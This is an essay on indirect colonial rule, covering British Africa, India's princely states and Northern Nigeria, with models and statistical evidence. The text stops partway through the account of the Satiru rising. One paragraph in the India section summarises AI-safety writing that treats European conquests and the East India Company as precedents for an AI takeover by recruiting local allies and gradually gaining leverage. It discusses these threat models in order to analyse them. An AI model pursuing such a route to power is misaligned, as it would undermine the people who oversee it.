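# Indirect rule: how empires governed through local chiefs, princes and councils

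## What indirect rule was and why empires used it

Under indirect rule, an outside power governs through local authorities that it recognizes, supervises and can remove. Under direct rule, its own officials govern down to the district level or below. The best-known cases of indirect rule come from the British Empire in India and Africa. Frederick Lugard, who governed Northern Nigeria, turned the practice into a written doctrine. But the practice is much older. Rome kept client kings along its borders, and the Ottomans worked through village chiefs and town notables.

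An intermediary is the local ruler, chief, council or cleric who governs on behalf of the outside power. In colonial Africa the usual word was "chief". Bolt and Gardner (2020) point out in *How Africans Shaped British Colonial Institutions* that British officials used it both for village heads they had appointed and for powerful emirs who had signed treaties with Britain. The outside power assigned an important ruler a resident, an officer who advised him, watched him and overruled him when necessary. District officers did much the same with lesser chiefs. A native authority was a chief or council to whom a British colony in Africa gave legal powers over a territory and the people assigned to it. It ran local courts, regulated land and markets, and usually collected the head tax (a fixed sum per adult) or the hut tax (a fixed sum per dwelling). Many native authorities later acquired a native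 treasury, a budget of their own funded by a fixed share of local taxes. Their courts applied customary law, meaning rules that the colonial state enforced as a people's own tradition, often after officials had written them down.

Direct and indirect rule are the ends of a scale. A government can leave land disputes to a chief and keep murder trials for itself, or let him collect a tax and then control how he spends it. Bolt and Gardner write that the two "were not distinct types", and Lord Hailey, a retired Indian civil servant who surveyed British administration in Africa, avoided the phrase "indirect rule" because he thought it imprecise. The share of court cases that customary courts heard is a rough measure of where a colony fell on the scale. In 1955 it ranged from under 40 percent in the Gambia and Southern Rhodesia to over 90 percent in Nigeria. Naseemullah and Staniland (2016), in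 *Indirect Rule and Varieties of Governance*, also object to the single label. They distinguish suzerain, hybrid and de jure governance from direct rule in South Asia, and argue that colonial governments chose among them according to their incentives in each territory.

### Few officers, little money, poor information

Anthony Kirk-Greene, a historian and former colonial officer, wrote in 1980 of the "thin white line" of British administrators in Africa. *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’* (Richens 2009) counts these administrators using staff lists and population records from the late 1930s. The count includes residents, district officers, and their assistants and cadets, but excludes the central administration and technical departments. The British colonies covered had 1,324 officers for 48.7 million people, about one for every 37,000. Without Sudan, the total is 1,229 officers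 for 42.9 million people, close to the 1,200 for 43 million that *The faint imprint of European* (2013) repeats from the writer Martin Meredith. Nigeria had 353 officers for 19.9 million people. The population figures are partly guesswork, and staff lists do not show who was on leave or ill, but no plausible correction would change the finding that there were few administrators relative to the population.

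Cost limited the number of European officials in the colonies. London expected each colony to cover its running costs from its own revenue, which was small. European officials were also expensive. Bolt, Gardner and colleagues (2022) note in *African Political Institutions and the Impact of Colonialism* that imperial capitals set these officials' pay, at levels extremely high by the standard of local incomes.

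A newly arrived officer could not tell who was able to pay, who had a claim to which field, or whom people obeyed. Hailey thought that knowing whom people obeyed was decisive. In a wartime text that Trask (2004) reprints for teachers, he advised officers to find "the real seat of indigenous native authority" before granting anyone legal powers. He also warned them against the easy course of dealing with the chief alone. This could offend custom, and it hid from the officer what people thought of a measure and let the native authority avoid responsibility by saying it was following government orders.

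This was hard advice to follow where nobody in particular ruled, and Hailey admitted that officials had made mistakes, above all in southeastern Nigeria. Officials could also misunderstand how a kingdom was governed. In 1939 the British still recognized the oba, or king, as the sole native authority in each of five Yoruba states in western Nigeria, though an oba would not normally have acted without his council. Officials added the councils to the legal arrangement only in the late 1940s.

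Such mistakes cost money, because people who did not accept a chief resisted his taxes and sometimes rebelled. Bolt and colleagues argue that inventing powerful chiefs rarely paid for this reason, and that officials who wanted cheap government generally did better to keep the institutions they found.

A colonizer should therefore have found indirect rule easier where a working state already existed. Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues (2011) generalize this claim in *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule*. They consider a dominant unit A, such as an empire or a national government, and a subordinate unit B, and treat the authority that A delegates to B as a continuum. They argue that, other things being equal, the more centralized B already is, the more indirect A's rule over it will be. The intuition is that a king with judges and tax collectors gives the outside power one person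 to bargain with and a chain of command underneath him.

The African evidence supports the claim better for the British empire than for the French. *Continuity or change?* found that in eight British colonies, officials put less effort into administration and gave native authorities more power where centralized institutions existed. French colonization ended the ruling lines of seven in ten precolonial polities, twice the British share. A usable kingdom made indirect rule possible, but the colonizer also had to want it. In Richens, however, the share of cases in customary courts across British colonies in mainland Africa falls as precolonial state development rises (the correlation is −0.40), contrary to the theory. The most likely explanation is that the court measure captures reliance on any chief, whether from an old dynasty or created by the British.

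If ignorance were the main reason for indirect rule, the practice should fade as rulers learn, and sometimes it does. *On the Origins of Direct Rule* describes armed groups in eastern Congo that at first govern through village chiefs, then collect more of the taxes themselves and take over the chief's role as judge. Garfias and Sellars (2017) trace a similar shift in Mexico. Spain first secured territory quickly through the encomienda, which gave members of an elite the right to take taxes and labor from the local population, then moved toward direct rule during the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. (The encomienda is indirect rule in a looser sense, since its holders were mostly Spaniards.) British Nigeria barely moved toward direct rule. It had 278 administrators in 1912 and 372 in 1938, while the population grew by nearly three million. By then the officers had had decades to learn,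 so money looks like the more lasting constraint there.

### A bargain between a government and its agent

Economists would call the relation between an empire and a chief a principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent better placed to do it but cannot see how hard the agent works. The chief keeps order and delivers tax. In return he gets a share of the tax, armed backing against his rivals, and a secure hold on his office as long as the government is satisfied with him.

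*The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) models such a bargain formally. In each period the government either leaves the agent alone or intervenes. If it leaves him alone, he secretly chooses whether to work at keeping order. A disturbance of random size follows. Large disturbances are more likely when he idles, but they can also happen when he works, so the government cannot tell negligence from bad luck. If the government intervenes, it keeps order itself and chooses how much force to use. Force beyond the necessary minimum hurts both sides and does nothing directly to prevent disturbances. Both sides would be better off with a hard-working agent than with an intervention, but the government prefers intervening to relying on an idle agent.

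Played once, this game ends in direct control. The agent has no reason to work, the government foresees as much, and it steps in with minimal force. Repetition makes indirect control possible, because the government can now punish large disturbances later. The agent works as long as the threat is just big enough:

β × [Φ(s\*, η) − Φ(s\*, 0)] × (C − P) = η

On the right, η is the burden of effort to the agent. On the left, β is the weight, between 0 and 1, that he gives to the next period. The government punishes any disturbance larger than s\*. Φ(s\*, η) is the probability that a disturbance stays below s\* if he works, and Φ(s\*, 0) is the probability if he idles, so the square bracket measures how much working raises his chance of avoiding punishment. C is the value to him of continued cooperation, and P is the value of his position once punishment begins. A harsher punishment widens the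 gap between C and P, which allows the government to forgive more disturbances.

Punishment cannot last forever, though, because a government that had to use costly force every year would rather switch to cheaper direct control, and the agent knows it. Force is credible only if cooperation will resume afterwards, and the more violent the intervention, the sooner cooperation has to resume. The model therefore produces repeated, temporary bouts of deliberately excessive violence, separated by periods in which the agent governs. Padró i Miquel and Yared find this pattern on Rome's German frontier, among other places, but they offer their historical cases as illustrations, not tests.

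Two extensions bring the model closer to colonial administration. In one, the government can also pay the agent, and it does so to reward calm. In the other, it can replace him. If replacing him is easy enough, the government punishes him only by dismissal; otherwise, it punishes him only by force. It would have been easy to replace a chief whom officials had picked from several equally acceptable men, but hard to replace a king whose subjects would accept nobody outside his family.

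### An invented district

In an invented example, a district has 10,000 households, each owing a hut tax of 10 shillings a year, so £5,000 is due (there were 20 shillings in a pound). To rule directly, the government would need four European officers at £600 each and another £1,000 for clerks and constables, a total of £3,400. Without a reliable list of households, its staff would collect only 60 percent of the tax, or £3,000, and the government would lose £400.

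Suppose the government rules through a chief instead. He knows the households and collects 90 percent of the £5,000 due in tax, or £4,500. He keeps a tenth of that, £450, and the government pays £600 for one officer to supervise him. This leaves the government £3,450.

The chief's next task is to keep order, which costs him £150 a year in gifts, trouble and quarrels with his own relatives. The chance of a serious riot in any year is 10 percent if he makes the effort and 30 percent if he does not. Losing his office would cost him £3,000, counting the income of later years. If the government dismissed him after every riot, the added risk from idling would cost him an expected £600, which is more than is needed to outweigh the £150 he would save. Dismissing him after one riot in four would lower that expected loss to £150, which is just enough. A diligent chief would also be reasonably secure,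 since he would lose his post through bad luck only about once in forty years.

In the formal model, the people of the district are little more than taxpayers and possible rioters. But the chief also took tribute before the conquest, and the people had ways to limit it. Suppose the elders would have deposed him if he took more than 5 shillings a household, and families would have started moving to the next chief's land if he took more than 8. He would therefore have stopped at 5 shillings, or £2,500 a year.

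Now the government's constables protect the chief from the elders. A family cannot escape the hut tax by moving away, because the next chief collects it too. On top of the official tax, the chief can therefore raise his own levies to 8 shillings (£4,000 in total) before families begin to leave, without being any greedier than before. If the government also ties each family to his register, so that it needs permission to move, the limit might rise to 12 shillings (£6,000).

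The government has some reason to tolerate a chief's extortion, since it acts as a kind of salary that costs the treasury nothing. With £4,000 in levies on top of his £450, the chief's office is worth about ten times as much to him, say £30,000, and the threat of dismissal after one riot in forty is now enough to keep him working. Heavier levies make riots more likely, and at some point the officer has to act. But he reacts to the riots rather than the extortion, so a chief who extorts people too scattered or too frightened to riot runs little risk.

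Mahmood Mamdani's phrase "decentralized despotism" implies that indirect rule normally made chiefs into despots in colonial Africa, but Bolt and colleagues give reason to doubt this. They coded the institutions of 463 local treasury areas in British Africa around 1950 and found that only 17 percent of native authorities consisted of a chief alone. Another 35 percent had a chief and a council, and 48 percent had only a council. A council that exists on paper may have little power, but hereditary title holders or popularly chosen members dominated nearly all of these councils, and areas with a legally recognized council spent a smaller share of their budgets on officials' salaries. However, the British had been reforming native authorities for two decades or more by 1950, so the figures are weaker evidence about the chiefs of 1910 or 1925.

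### Four questions for every case

The example turns on a few arrangements that differed widely between empires, and often between neighboring districts. Four questions bring them out.

1. Who appoints the intermediary, and who can remove him? If only the outside power can, accountability runs upward. If the people he governs can, it runs downward. Many systems mixed the two, as when a family or council chose a ruler and an official had to approve the choice.

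2. Who keeps the tax, and who decides how to spend it? Bolt and Gardner found that in 1947 the council of North Kavirondo in Kenya spent about 30 percent of its budget on education and 9 percent on administration, mainly the salaries of chiefs and councilors. The Mlange native authority in Nyasaland spent 47 percent on administration. Owning a treasury did not mean controlling it, either: Hailey reported that in most cases a district officer had to countersign every check.

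3. Who makes the law, and who says what custom is? A chief who sits as judge and also testifies to tradition can improve his own claims to land and labor. One British official in the Gold Coast, whom Richens quotes, complained that few people knew much ancient tradition but that the manufacture of new tradition had become a rural industry.

4. How can subjects resist a bad ruler, or leave him? In much of precolonial Africa a leader's wealth and standing depended on attracting followers, and communities usually welcomed outsiders. Colonial governments assigned people to tribes, each with its own customary law, and policed boundaries that had once been loose. In Kenya, Maasai herders had often taken refuge among neighboring farmers when they gave up herding. Under colonial rule the line between Maasai and Kikuyu hardened, and that way out narrowed.

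## India's princely states under British paramountcy

India had the largest system of indirect rule in the British Empire, and officials later carried parts of it to Africa. Around 1910 Britain recognized about 680 princely states, kingdoms in which a hereditary Indian ruler governed his own subjects while the British controlled defense and foreign policy. *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer 2010) reports that they made up about 45 percent of the land and 23 percent of the population of the Indian empire, excluding Burma and Sind. Some consisted of a few villages, while Hyderabad had nearly ten million people in the 1890s. Judicial powers varied by class of ruler, from sentencing their own subjects to death in the top class to trying only small civil suits in the third.

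Britain's supremacy over all these rulers was called paramountcy. Treaties defined part of it, and officials left the rest vague. According to the *Imperial Gazetteer*, an official handbook that Iyer quotes, even a territory's status as a state depended on "the present action of the British paramount power".

### From ally to dependent

The East India Company began as a London trading firm and became the effective ruler of Bengal in the 1760s. It was too weak to govern the rest of India, and it wanted friendly territory between its own lands and the stronger Maratha and Sikh powers. Its main tool was the subsidiary treaty, under which an Indian ruler gave up his own foreign policy and paid for a force of Company troops to protect him from his neighbors and relatives. These treaties enlarged the Company's army at the rulers' expense, and a ruler could not easily send the troops away.

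The Company also posted a resident at the ruler's court. Officially the resident was a diplomat, but he controlled the ruler's correspondence with other courts, kept paid informants and could call on troops nearby. He mattered most when a ruler died. Few ruling families had a fixed rule of succession, so there were often several candidates, and the one the Company backed usually won and paid for the favor.

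Awadh, a rich state on the Ganges plain that the British called Oudh, came under the East India Company's control in stages. Its ruler, Shuja-ud-Daula, lost a battle to the Company in 1764, and the Company let him keep most of his territory in return for 5 million rupees and an alliance. In 1773 he agreed to pay 210,000 rupees a month for a brigade of Company troops whenever he used it, and a resident soon arrived. When he died in 1775, the Company's council in Calcutta decided that his death had ended their treaty. His son had to sign a new one that raised the monthly charge to 260,000 rupees and ceded Benares to the Company.

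At the next succession, in 1797, the Company recognized one heir, Wazir Ali, then deposed him within months in favor of an uncle, Saadat Ali Khan, who promised 7.6 million rupees a year, more than twice the charge of 1775. In 1801 the governor-general, Lord Wellesley, took about half of Awadh in place of the payments. The ruler also had to promise policies "conducive to the prosperity of his subjects", which gave the Company a permanent ground for complaint. In 1848 a new governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, wrote privately that Awadh and Hyderabad were on the "highroad to be taken under our management". He annexed Awadh for misrule in 1856.

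The Company had probably helped cause the misrule it complained of. Its demands led the ruler to press his tax collectors for more money, and they in turn pressed the landholders. Because he could rely on the Company's troops, he did not need to keep either group content.

Most territory changed hands more abruptly. Iyer sorts the 269 modern districts that came under direct rule by how Britain got them: 176 by conquest, 61 by cession or grant (usually because a ruler could not pay his debts or tribute), 15 for misrule and 17 for lack of an heir. After winning battles in central India in 1817 and 1818, the Company no longer needed to treat any Indian ruler as an equal. The remaining rulers could not make war, deal with other states or hire Europeans without its permission, and most paid tribute, sometimes more than a quarter of their revenue.

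A 2021 essay in The India Forum describes constant negotiation in which the British were stronger, but the maharajas could use the system to their advantage and resist. It objects to the term "indirect rule" because the term suggests that the princes were puppets. They were not, so the warning is fair. But the term can still apply, because an outside power can hold the right to remove a ruler and still have to bargain with him.

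Some writers on artificial intelligence use European conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a small force with a moderate lead in technology and cunning can sometimes overpower much larger societies, largely by recruiting local allies. His cases are the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru and the Portuguese seizure of Indian Ocean ports. He warns that he is no historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI. He later added that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories. A January 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong uses the East India Company as an example of a firm with narrow commercial goals that drifted into government as its leverage grew. Both pieces concern winning power more than governing afterward.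 Awadh fits the essay's account of gradual drift better, since 92 years passed between the Company's victory and annexation.

### The Doctrine of Lapse and the promise of 1858

Indian rulers who had no son often adopted one, and governors-general before Dalhousie had usually accepted the adopted heir. Between 1836 and 1847 rulers of fifteen states died without a natural heir, and the Company annexed only one of those states for that reason. Dalhousie announced in 1848 that he would refuse such adoptions unless there was a strong political reason to allow them, and that if he refused one, the state would "lapse" to the Company. Under this Doctrine of Lapse he took Satara, Sambalpur, Jhansi and Nagpur.

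In 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's Bengal army mutinied. Many came from Awadh, and the mutiny grew into a wider revolt there and elsewhere in northern India. Its leaders included the widow of Jhansi's last ruler, whose adopted son Dalhousie had refused to recognize as heir. Historians disagree about whether the revolt was a war of independence, a defense of religion or a dispute over pay and careers. British officials saw that many surviving princes had sent them troops and sheltered Europeans. When the Crown took over from the Company in 1858, Queen Victoria's proclamation declared, "We desire no extension of our present territorial possessions." Lord Canning, the first viceroy, sent the princes written guarantees that Britain would recognize adopted heirs. Within present-day India, the British added only one more district, which they got from Gwalior in a swap.

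The proclamation also promised respect for India's old rights and customs, which became something of an official philosophy over the following decades. Its best-known theorist was Henry Maine, a jurist who served as law member of the viceroy's council from 1862 to 1869. Maine held that Indian villages lived by custom and inherited status, and that British courts and contracts were breaking up this order. If so, a government with few officers had good reason to leave existing authorities in place. Maine also gave paramountcy a legal basis in an 1864 opinion on the small states of Kathiawar. He argued that sovereignty consists of separate powers that can be divided among rulers, so a prince could hold the power to tax and judge while Britain held the power to make war.

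Canning limited Britain's respect for custom by reserving the right to correct abuses that might threaten the country "with anarchy or disturbance", and his successors often used that right. In 21 of the 71 states that Iyer studied, the British deposed a ruler between 1858 and 1947. They usually replaced him with a brother, son or cousin, or ran the state temporarily through a regent. Lord Curzon, viceroy from 1899 to 1905, removed or suspended fifteen rulers. Otherwise, a prince kept the taxes left after paying tribute, made his own laws and passed the throne to his family, provided that Britain approved the heir. Subjects who opposed him had their best chance when trouble was serious enough for the resident to intervene.

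### Rulers who died without heirs

Comparing British and princely territory is not enough to show whether people fared better under princes or British officers, because the British chose what to annex. The districts they took get about 1,500 millimeters of rain a year, against about 1,080 in former princely districts, and have less barren land. Farm yields were higher in the annexed districts after independence, but this may be only because the British took better land.

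The Doctrine of Lapse offers a way around the problem, because whether a ruler died without a natural heir between 1848 and 1856 probably had little to do with his state's soil or government, yet it largely decided whether Britain annexed the state. Iyer starts from the 73 states, covering 181 modern districts, that Britain had not annexed by 1847. In eight of them, with 20 districts, the ruler died without a natural heir during Dalhousie's term. Dalhousie wanted to annex all eight but annexed only four, with 16 districts. He failed to annex the others for reasons outside his control. For example, the Company's directors in London overruled him on Karauli, and an earlier agreement protected Orchha. Of the 65 remaining states, with 161 districts, he annexed three, with 18 districts.

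An heirless death thus raised a district's chance of annexation from about 11 percent to 80 percent. After adjusting for geography, Iyer puts the increase at 67 percentage points. She then compares all the districts with an heirless death to all the others, whether or not Britain annexed them, and scales up the difference. In 1981 and 1991, the share of villages with a middle school was 6.1 points lower in the districts with an heirless death, so:

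effect of direct rule = −6.1 ÷ 0.67 ≈ −9.1 percentage points

The table gives her estimates of this effect for several public goods, next to the estimates for 2011 from *The Colonial Legacy in India* (Iyer and Weir, 2024). An asterisk marks estimates statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Villages with a | Average share, 1981 and 1991 | Effect of direct rule, 1981 and 1991 (points) | Effect of direct rule, 2011 (points) |
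|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school | 77.2% | −1.1 | +5.4 |
| Middle school | 24.9% | −9.1* | −0.6 |
| High school | 12.6% | −6.5 | −8.1 |
| Primary health center | 4.2% | −3.1* | −3.2 |
| Health subcenter | 7.5% | −5.3* | −2.9 |
| Road | 43.4% | −19.8* | +0.6 |

Relative to the averages, direct rule left 37 percent fewer villages with middle schools, 70 percent fewer with health subcenters and 46 percent fewer with roads. Directly ruled areas also had higher infant mortality in 1991, by 27 deaths per thousand births against an average of 80, and a poverty rate 12 percentage points higher in 1993. Their apparent advantage in farming disappeared.

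A ruler's death without an heir might do lasting damage by itself, for instance through a long quarrel over the throne, so Iyer looked at such deaths from 1858 to 1884, when they no longer led to annexation. Across all the public goods combined, the gap for these later deaths was 2.3 points and statistically insignificant, compared with 5.1 points for the deaths under Dalhousie. A more serious problem is that only four states lapsed. The 5.1-point gap also falls to 1.3 points when she compares districts only within the same modern Indian state, so the direction of the result looks more reliable than its size.

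### Why the princes came out ahead

The princes did tax more, at 3.42 rupees per head in the 1890s against 2.47 in British India, but adjusting for taxes hardly changes the estimates. The gap also predated independence. Travancore announced free primary education in 1817, and Baroda made primary schooling compulsory in 1892, 28 years before the British did so in the neighboring Central Provinces. In 1911, when only about 5 percent of people could read and write, literacy was 3.5 percentage points lower in areas the British ruled directly.

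Iyer instead looks to incentives for an explanation. A typical princely state had four or five rulers between 1858 and 1947, while British India had 24 governors-general. In 1936 two-thirds of British India's district officers had been in their posts for less than a year. A prince who did badly could lose his throne, whereas a district officer could expect a transfer. Princely areas where the British had deposed a ruler did no better than directly ruled ones, so the advantage came from the states whose rulers had kept their thrones.

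This fits the idea that the threat of removal disciplined princes but does not establish it, because all princes lived under the same threat. The comparison mostly shows that places with bad rulers fared worse. The effect of a king's long tenure is also nearly impossible to separate statistically from the effect of princely rule itself. British India offers better evidence. Districts where landlords collected the land tax had fewer public goods than districts where cultivators paid it directly. These landlords were also intermediaries, but they could lose their position only by failing to pay the government.

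Iyer and Weir find that the gaps in schools, clinics and roads were no longer statistically significant by 2001. They credit programs aimed at underserved places, above all the Minimum Needs Program of the 1970s. The 2001 result doesn't show that the gaps had closed, however, because the estimate for middle schools was still −8 points, almost the same as in 1991 but less precise. By 2011 the gaps in middle schools and roads had clearly closed, but the estimates for high schools and health centers are too noisy to show whether those gaps had. Phillips and Iyer (2026) also stress targeting in *The long shadow of British rule*, a podcast on this research, noting that fertilizer subsidies went to everyone and the gap in fertilizer use between landlord districts and the rest widened.

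Findings on other outcomes are mixed. Kundu and Vats (2025), in *The Geography of Corporate Investment*, compared neighboring districts and found investment 8 to 10 percent lower on the formerly British side, which they link to the destruction of older business organizations in the cotton trade. Nandwani and Roychowdhury's *British Colonialism and Women Empowerment in India*, which also uses the lapse method, found that women did better in formerly British districts. Batabyal (2026), in *Did British Rule Leave Indian Women Better Off in the Long Run?*, reports their figures. Women in these districts are about 5 percentage points more likely to have a job, 10 points more likely to run their own bank account and 7 points less likely to have suffered violence from a partner in the past year. The most likely explanations are British bans on practices such as child marriage and the Indian reform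 movements of the nineteenth century. If so, leaving custom to the princes disadvantaged women in ways that a count of schools and roads would not show.

### Princely rule and the Maoist insurgency

The Maoist, or Naxalite, insurgency began in West Bengal in the late 1960s, and India's government declared it effectively over on March 31, 2026. *After Red Corridor* (Yadav 2026) reports that the official count of affected districts fell from 126 in 2014 to zero by the spring of 2026. The rebels had been strong in some poor, forested districts and absent from others that looked much the same.

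*Colonial Origins of Maoist Insurgency in India* (Mukherjee 2013) traces differences in Maoist control between districts to indirect rule, including rule through landlords. The insurgency had two early centers, one in the landlord districts of Bihar and its surroundings, and the other farther south in former princely territory such as Bastar and the Telangana region of Hyderabad. Mukherjee argues that landlord rule left inequality of land and caste, while princely rule left a thin administration that neglected tribal communities. Using Home Ministry data on districts across India, he finds that Maoist control was more likely in districts that had either form of rule, after adjusting for terrain, poverty, land inequality and the share of tribal and low-caste people.

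The British may have left the most ungovernable places to princes, and these places would have rebelled anyway. Mukherjee addresses this problem with two natural experiments. The first uses major European wars, when Britain was short of money and officials in India were more willing to sign treaties with rulers on their frontier than to annex them. The second uses the 1860s, when the government turned some landlord estates in the Central Provinces into princely states. This was part of a policy to win over princes after the revolt, though the revolt had not reached those provinces. With these methods, the link between princely rule and insurgency holds, but the link between landlord rule and insurgency does not always hold. The first method's weakness is that a war in Europe could affect a frontier district in other ways, for example by changing how much tribute the British demanded.

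In *Conquest and Conflict*, Verghese and Teitelbaum blame British rule for creating grievances among low-caste and tribal people, and an earlier version of their argument singled out direct rule. Scholars disagree partly because they measure different things. Mukherjee tracks where the rebels first gained control in the 1980s and 1990s, while several rival studies count violence after about 2005, when the movement had spread well beyond its original bases.

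*Maoist Insurgency in Chhattisgarh* (Mukherjee 2021) describes princely rule in and around Bastar as a combination of a weak state and despotic collection of land revenue. This can be reconciled with Iyer's findings, because an average across some seventy states can favor the princes even if a few of them governed their forests very badly. Baroda's schools, for example, did not help people in Bastar. Iyer and Mukherjee also both find harm from landlords, whom the government left alone as long as they paid.

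## Emirs and native treasuries in Northern Nigeria

The Sokoto Caliphate was a Muslim empire of about thirty emirates in what is now northern Nigeria and neighboring countries. Fulani reformers founded it in a holy war between 1804 and 1808. They took over several Hausa kingdoms and adopted their language and much of their administration. Each emirate had an emir who ruled under the sultan at Sokoto, and this centralized structure was well suited to indirect rule.

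### Conquest and reappointment

Lugard became high commissioner of the new Protectorate of Northern Nigeria in 1900. He had a claim inherited from a trading firm, the Royal Niger Company, and a small army of African soldiers under British officers, the West African Frontier Force. The southern emirates submitted first. According to *Northern Nigeria*, a memorandum on taxation (Lugard 1907), peasants there then stopped paying tax because they saw that their emirs no longer had armies, while the emirs waited to see who would win in the north.

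Lugard's troops took Kano and Sokoto early in 1903. The sultan, Attahiru, fled east. *Revolutionary Mahdism and Resistance to Early Colonial Rule in Northern Nigeria* (Hogendorn and Lovejoy, 1979) estimates that tens of thousands of people joined him. Many hoped he would lead them to the Mahdi, the redeemer they expected at the end of the world. British troops caught up with him at Bormi and killed him.

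The British kept the sultanate and installed a new sultan, Attahiru II. Elsewhere, according to History Today's *The Fall of Kano*, Lugard confirmed emirs who agreed to take guidance from a resident. He promised not to interfere with Islamic religion and law, banned slave trading and said that domestic slavery would end gradually. The high commissioner could depose any emir.

Muslim officials had to justify serving a Christian government. The vizier of Sokoto, Muhammad al-Bukhari, argued that if the believers emigrated, the country would become a land of unbelief. He concluded that some Muslims had a duty to stay in office and protect the rest, even if serving looked like treason.

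### Lugard's doctrine

Lugard said in an early annual report that he would work through the Fulani rulers if they observed the "fundamental laws of humanity and justice" (quoted in Owolade, *Imperial law and native authority*, 2025). He developed the idea in the *Political Memoranda* (his instructions to his officers) and in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1922). The dual mandate was a colonial power's supposed duty to develop Africa's resources for the wider world and to advance Africans.

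Lugard wanted chiefs to be part of a single government, with their own duties and rank. Unlike the many Indian princes who had treaties, an emir held his position only by appointment. Birth could make a man eligible for office, but Lugard held that a chief had no right to position or power unless he served the state properly. He thought the Fulani were capable rulers but that only "ceaseless vigilance" by British staff would stop them from oppressing the peasants.

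The men who lost most from this rule were the titled courtiers in the emirs' capitals. Many held fiefs of villages scattered across an emirate, and lived in the capital on what their agents extracted from the villagers. Lugard offered them compact districts instead, on condition that they lived there, kept order and collected the tax. In Kano, officials took each man's largest town and added neighboring towns until the new district could pay as much as his old villages had. The most influential men got the districts farthest from the city. In Nupe, the fief holders refused the offer and found other work.

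Courtiers with no useful function became the emir's own expense. Lugard expected that an emir on a fixed income would soon stop replacing them.

### One year's tax

Before the British conquest, farmers paid a tithe on grain, herders paid one on cattle, and conquered non-Muslim peoples paid tribute, often in slaves. There were also taxes on dye pits, weavers, butchers and much else. In 1904 Lugard gave the government a legal share of the taxes on land and produce. A 1906 proclamation combined nearly all the taxes into one general tax, with a separate cattle tax for nomads, and outlawed any tax it did not authorize.

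A resident or his assistant was supposed to visit every village. He asked the emir's officials, the former collectors and the villagers what the village used to pay, subtracted the later extortions, and set a total according to the village's present wealth. The village head divided this total among the households and passed the money to the district head. The village head also received a paper in Hausa and Arabic stating the total, so that villagers could check whether he was asking for too much. If he was, they could appeal to the assistant resident.

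In 1906 the general tax in Bornu, an old kingdom east of the caliphate whose ruler had the title of shehu, raised £13,585. The collectors brought all of it to the resident, who divided it. The government took £6,793, or half, while the shehu got £4,134, district heads £1,888 and village heads £770. The shehu received another £935 or so from the cattle tax, fees on appointments, death duties, gifts and court fines, which brought his income to about £5,069. Across all of Bornu province, the general and cattle taxes together averaged ninepence per adult.

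The tax split varied with the ruler's standing. In Sokoto the government took only a quarter of the general tax, out of regard for the sultan's religious position. Where there was no emir it took at least 75 percent, and up to 95 percent where there were only village heads. For the whole protectorate, Lugard put the two taxes at £126,135, with £67,017 for the government and £59,118 for the emirs and chiefs.

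The government collected much less than that at first. Many people paid in cowrie shells, worth about 1,400 to the shilling in Kano, and officials had great trouble turning them into cash. In the financial year 1905–06 the government's land revenue was £34,002, less than the £40,494 it made from caravan tolls, which it had taken away from the emirs altogether.

At this stage the emirs and chiefs were still living on percentages. Country Studies' *Frederick Lugard*, a Library of Congress summary, lists the separation of each emirate's treasury from the emir's private purse among Lugard's first acts. But in his own memorandum of November 1906, Lugard still recommended replacing the percentages with fixed salaries at some later date, which suggests that the separation came later. Full native treasuries, which officials called by the Arabic name *bait-el-mal*, began under his successors. These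 treasuries paid the emir a salary and used the rest of the emirate's share to pay for its judges, police, clerks and public works.

Paying emirs a salary instead of a percentage of what their people paid weakened one of the main incentives for extortion, because a salaried emir could gain from higher payments only by collecting illegally. But a salary was also easier for a resident to cut or stop.

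### Courts, police and the resident's veto

Islamic judges, called alkalis, continued to hear disputes over land, debt and divorce, and Islamic courts could also try serious crimes. Some rulers took a share of court fines, but the emirs of Sokoto and Kano refused, saying that justice came from God and nobody should profit from it.

British law allowed courts to apply "native law", which in the emirates meant mainly Islamic law, only where it was not "repugnant" to British ideas of justice. Owolade argues that this condition let officials rewrite the law as they liked. In his best example, officials drew on a reading of Islamic law under which conquered land belonged to the ruler's office, and concluded that the British Crown had acquired it by defeating the emirs. He also describes how the mufti, once an independent legal expert, ended up keeping minutes for British officers.

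The emirs kept their own police, the dogarai. In 1902 the dogarai of Bida arrested a preacher who had called for the expulsion of both the British and the emir, and the native court gave him six months in the town dungeon. Two years later the sultan reported a preacher named Maikaho, who had declared himself the Mahdi at the town of Satiru. The acting resident left the trial to an Islamic court, but told the sultan to consult him before passing sentence. Maikaho died around the end of February 1904.

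An emir could choose his officials, but only with the resident's agreement, and he had to give the resident an adequate reason for dismissing or punishing one. Lugard thought this had completely stopped the sale of offices, which had encouraged emirs to dismiss officeholders so they could charge the replacements.

### Slavery and the Satiru rising

Britain had partly justified the conquest as a campaign against slavery, but the emirs and their officials lived off estates that slaves farmed. Lugard's Slavery Proclamation of 1901 was a compromise. Courts would no longer recognize people as property, so a slave could assert his freedom, but owning slaves was not a crime. Children born to slaves after British rule began were free.

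At least several hundred thousand slaves left their masters in the early years, according to Country Studies. Officials used vagrancy laws and control over land to slow the exodus. Slaves could apply to an Islamic court for their freedom, though few did. Many slaves and their descendants went on working for the same families throughout the colonial period.

Lugard saw the new tax as part of the solution. It gave the ruling class an income without slave raids, and it made freed people earn coin. It also placed any settlement of runaways under the nearest district head. Hogendorn and Lovejoy write that people in the caliphate had protested more often by moving away than by open rebellion. Moving elsewhere within the protectorate now offered much less of an escape.

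Satiru was this kind of refuge. Poor clerics had founded it about 20 kilometers from Sokoto around 1894, and it had grown to some 5,000 people, including runaway slaves. It paid no tax to Sokoto and sent no labor, before or after the conquest. Dan Makafo, a nearly blind preacher, arrived in January 1906, having just led a rising against the French across the border.

On February 14 the acting resident, Hillary, marched out to intimidate the town. He rode ahead to talk and blocked his soldiers' line of fire. The townspeople, armed mostly with hoes and axes, killed him and routed the detachment, which lost three white officers and 25 African soldiers.

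The sultan sided with the British, but many of his subjects were less willing to support them. Three days later one of his senior officials led 3,000 men against Satiru, but they refused to attack. A Sokoto cleric wrote that the British had conquered and taxed the country and could now fight their own wars. For three weeks the British could do little but wait for reinforcements. Almost every emir in British territory pledged support, and the sultan arranged food for the soldiers on the road, as an officer reported in The Gazette.

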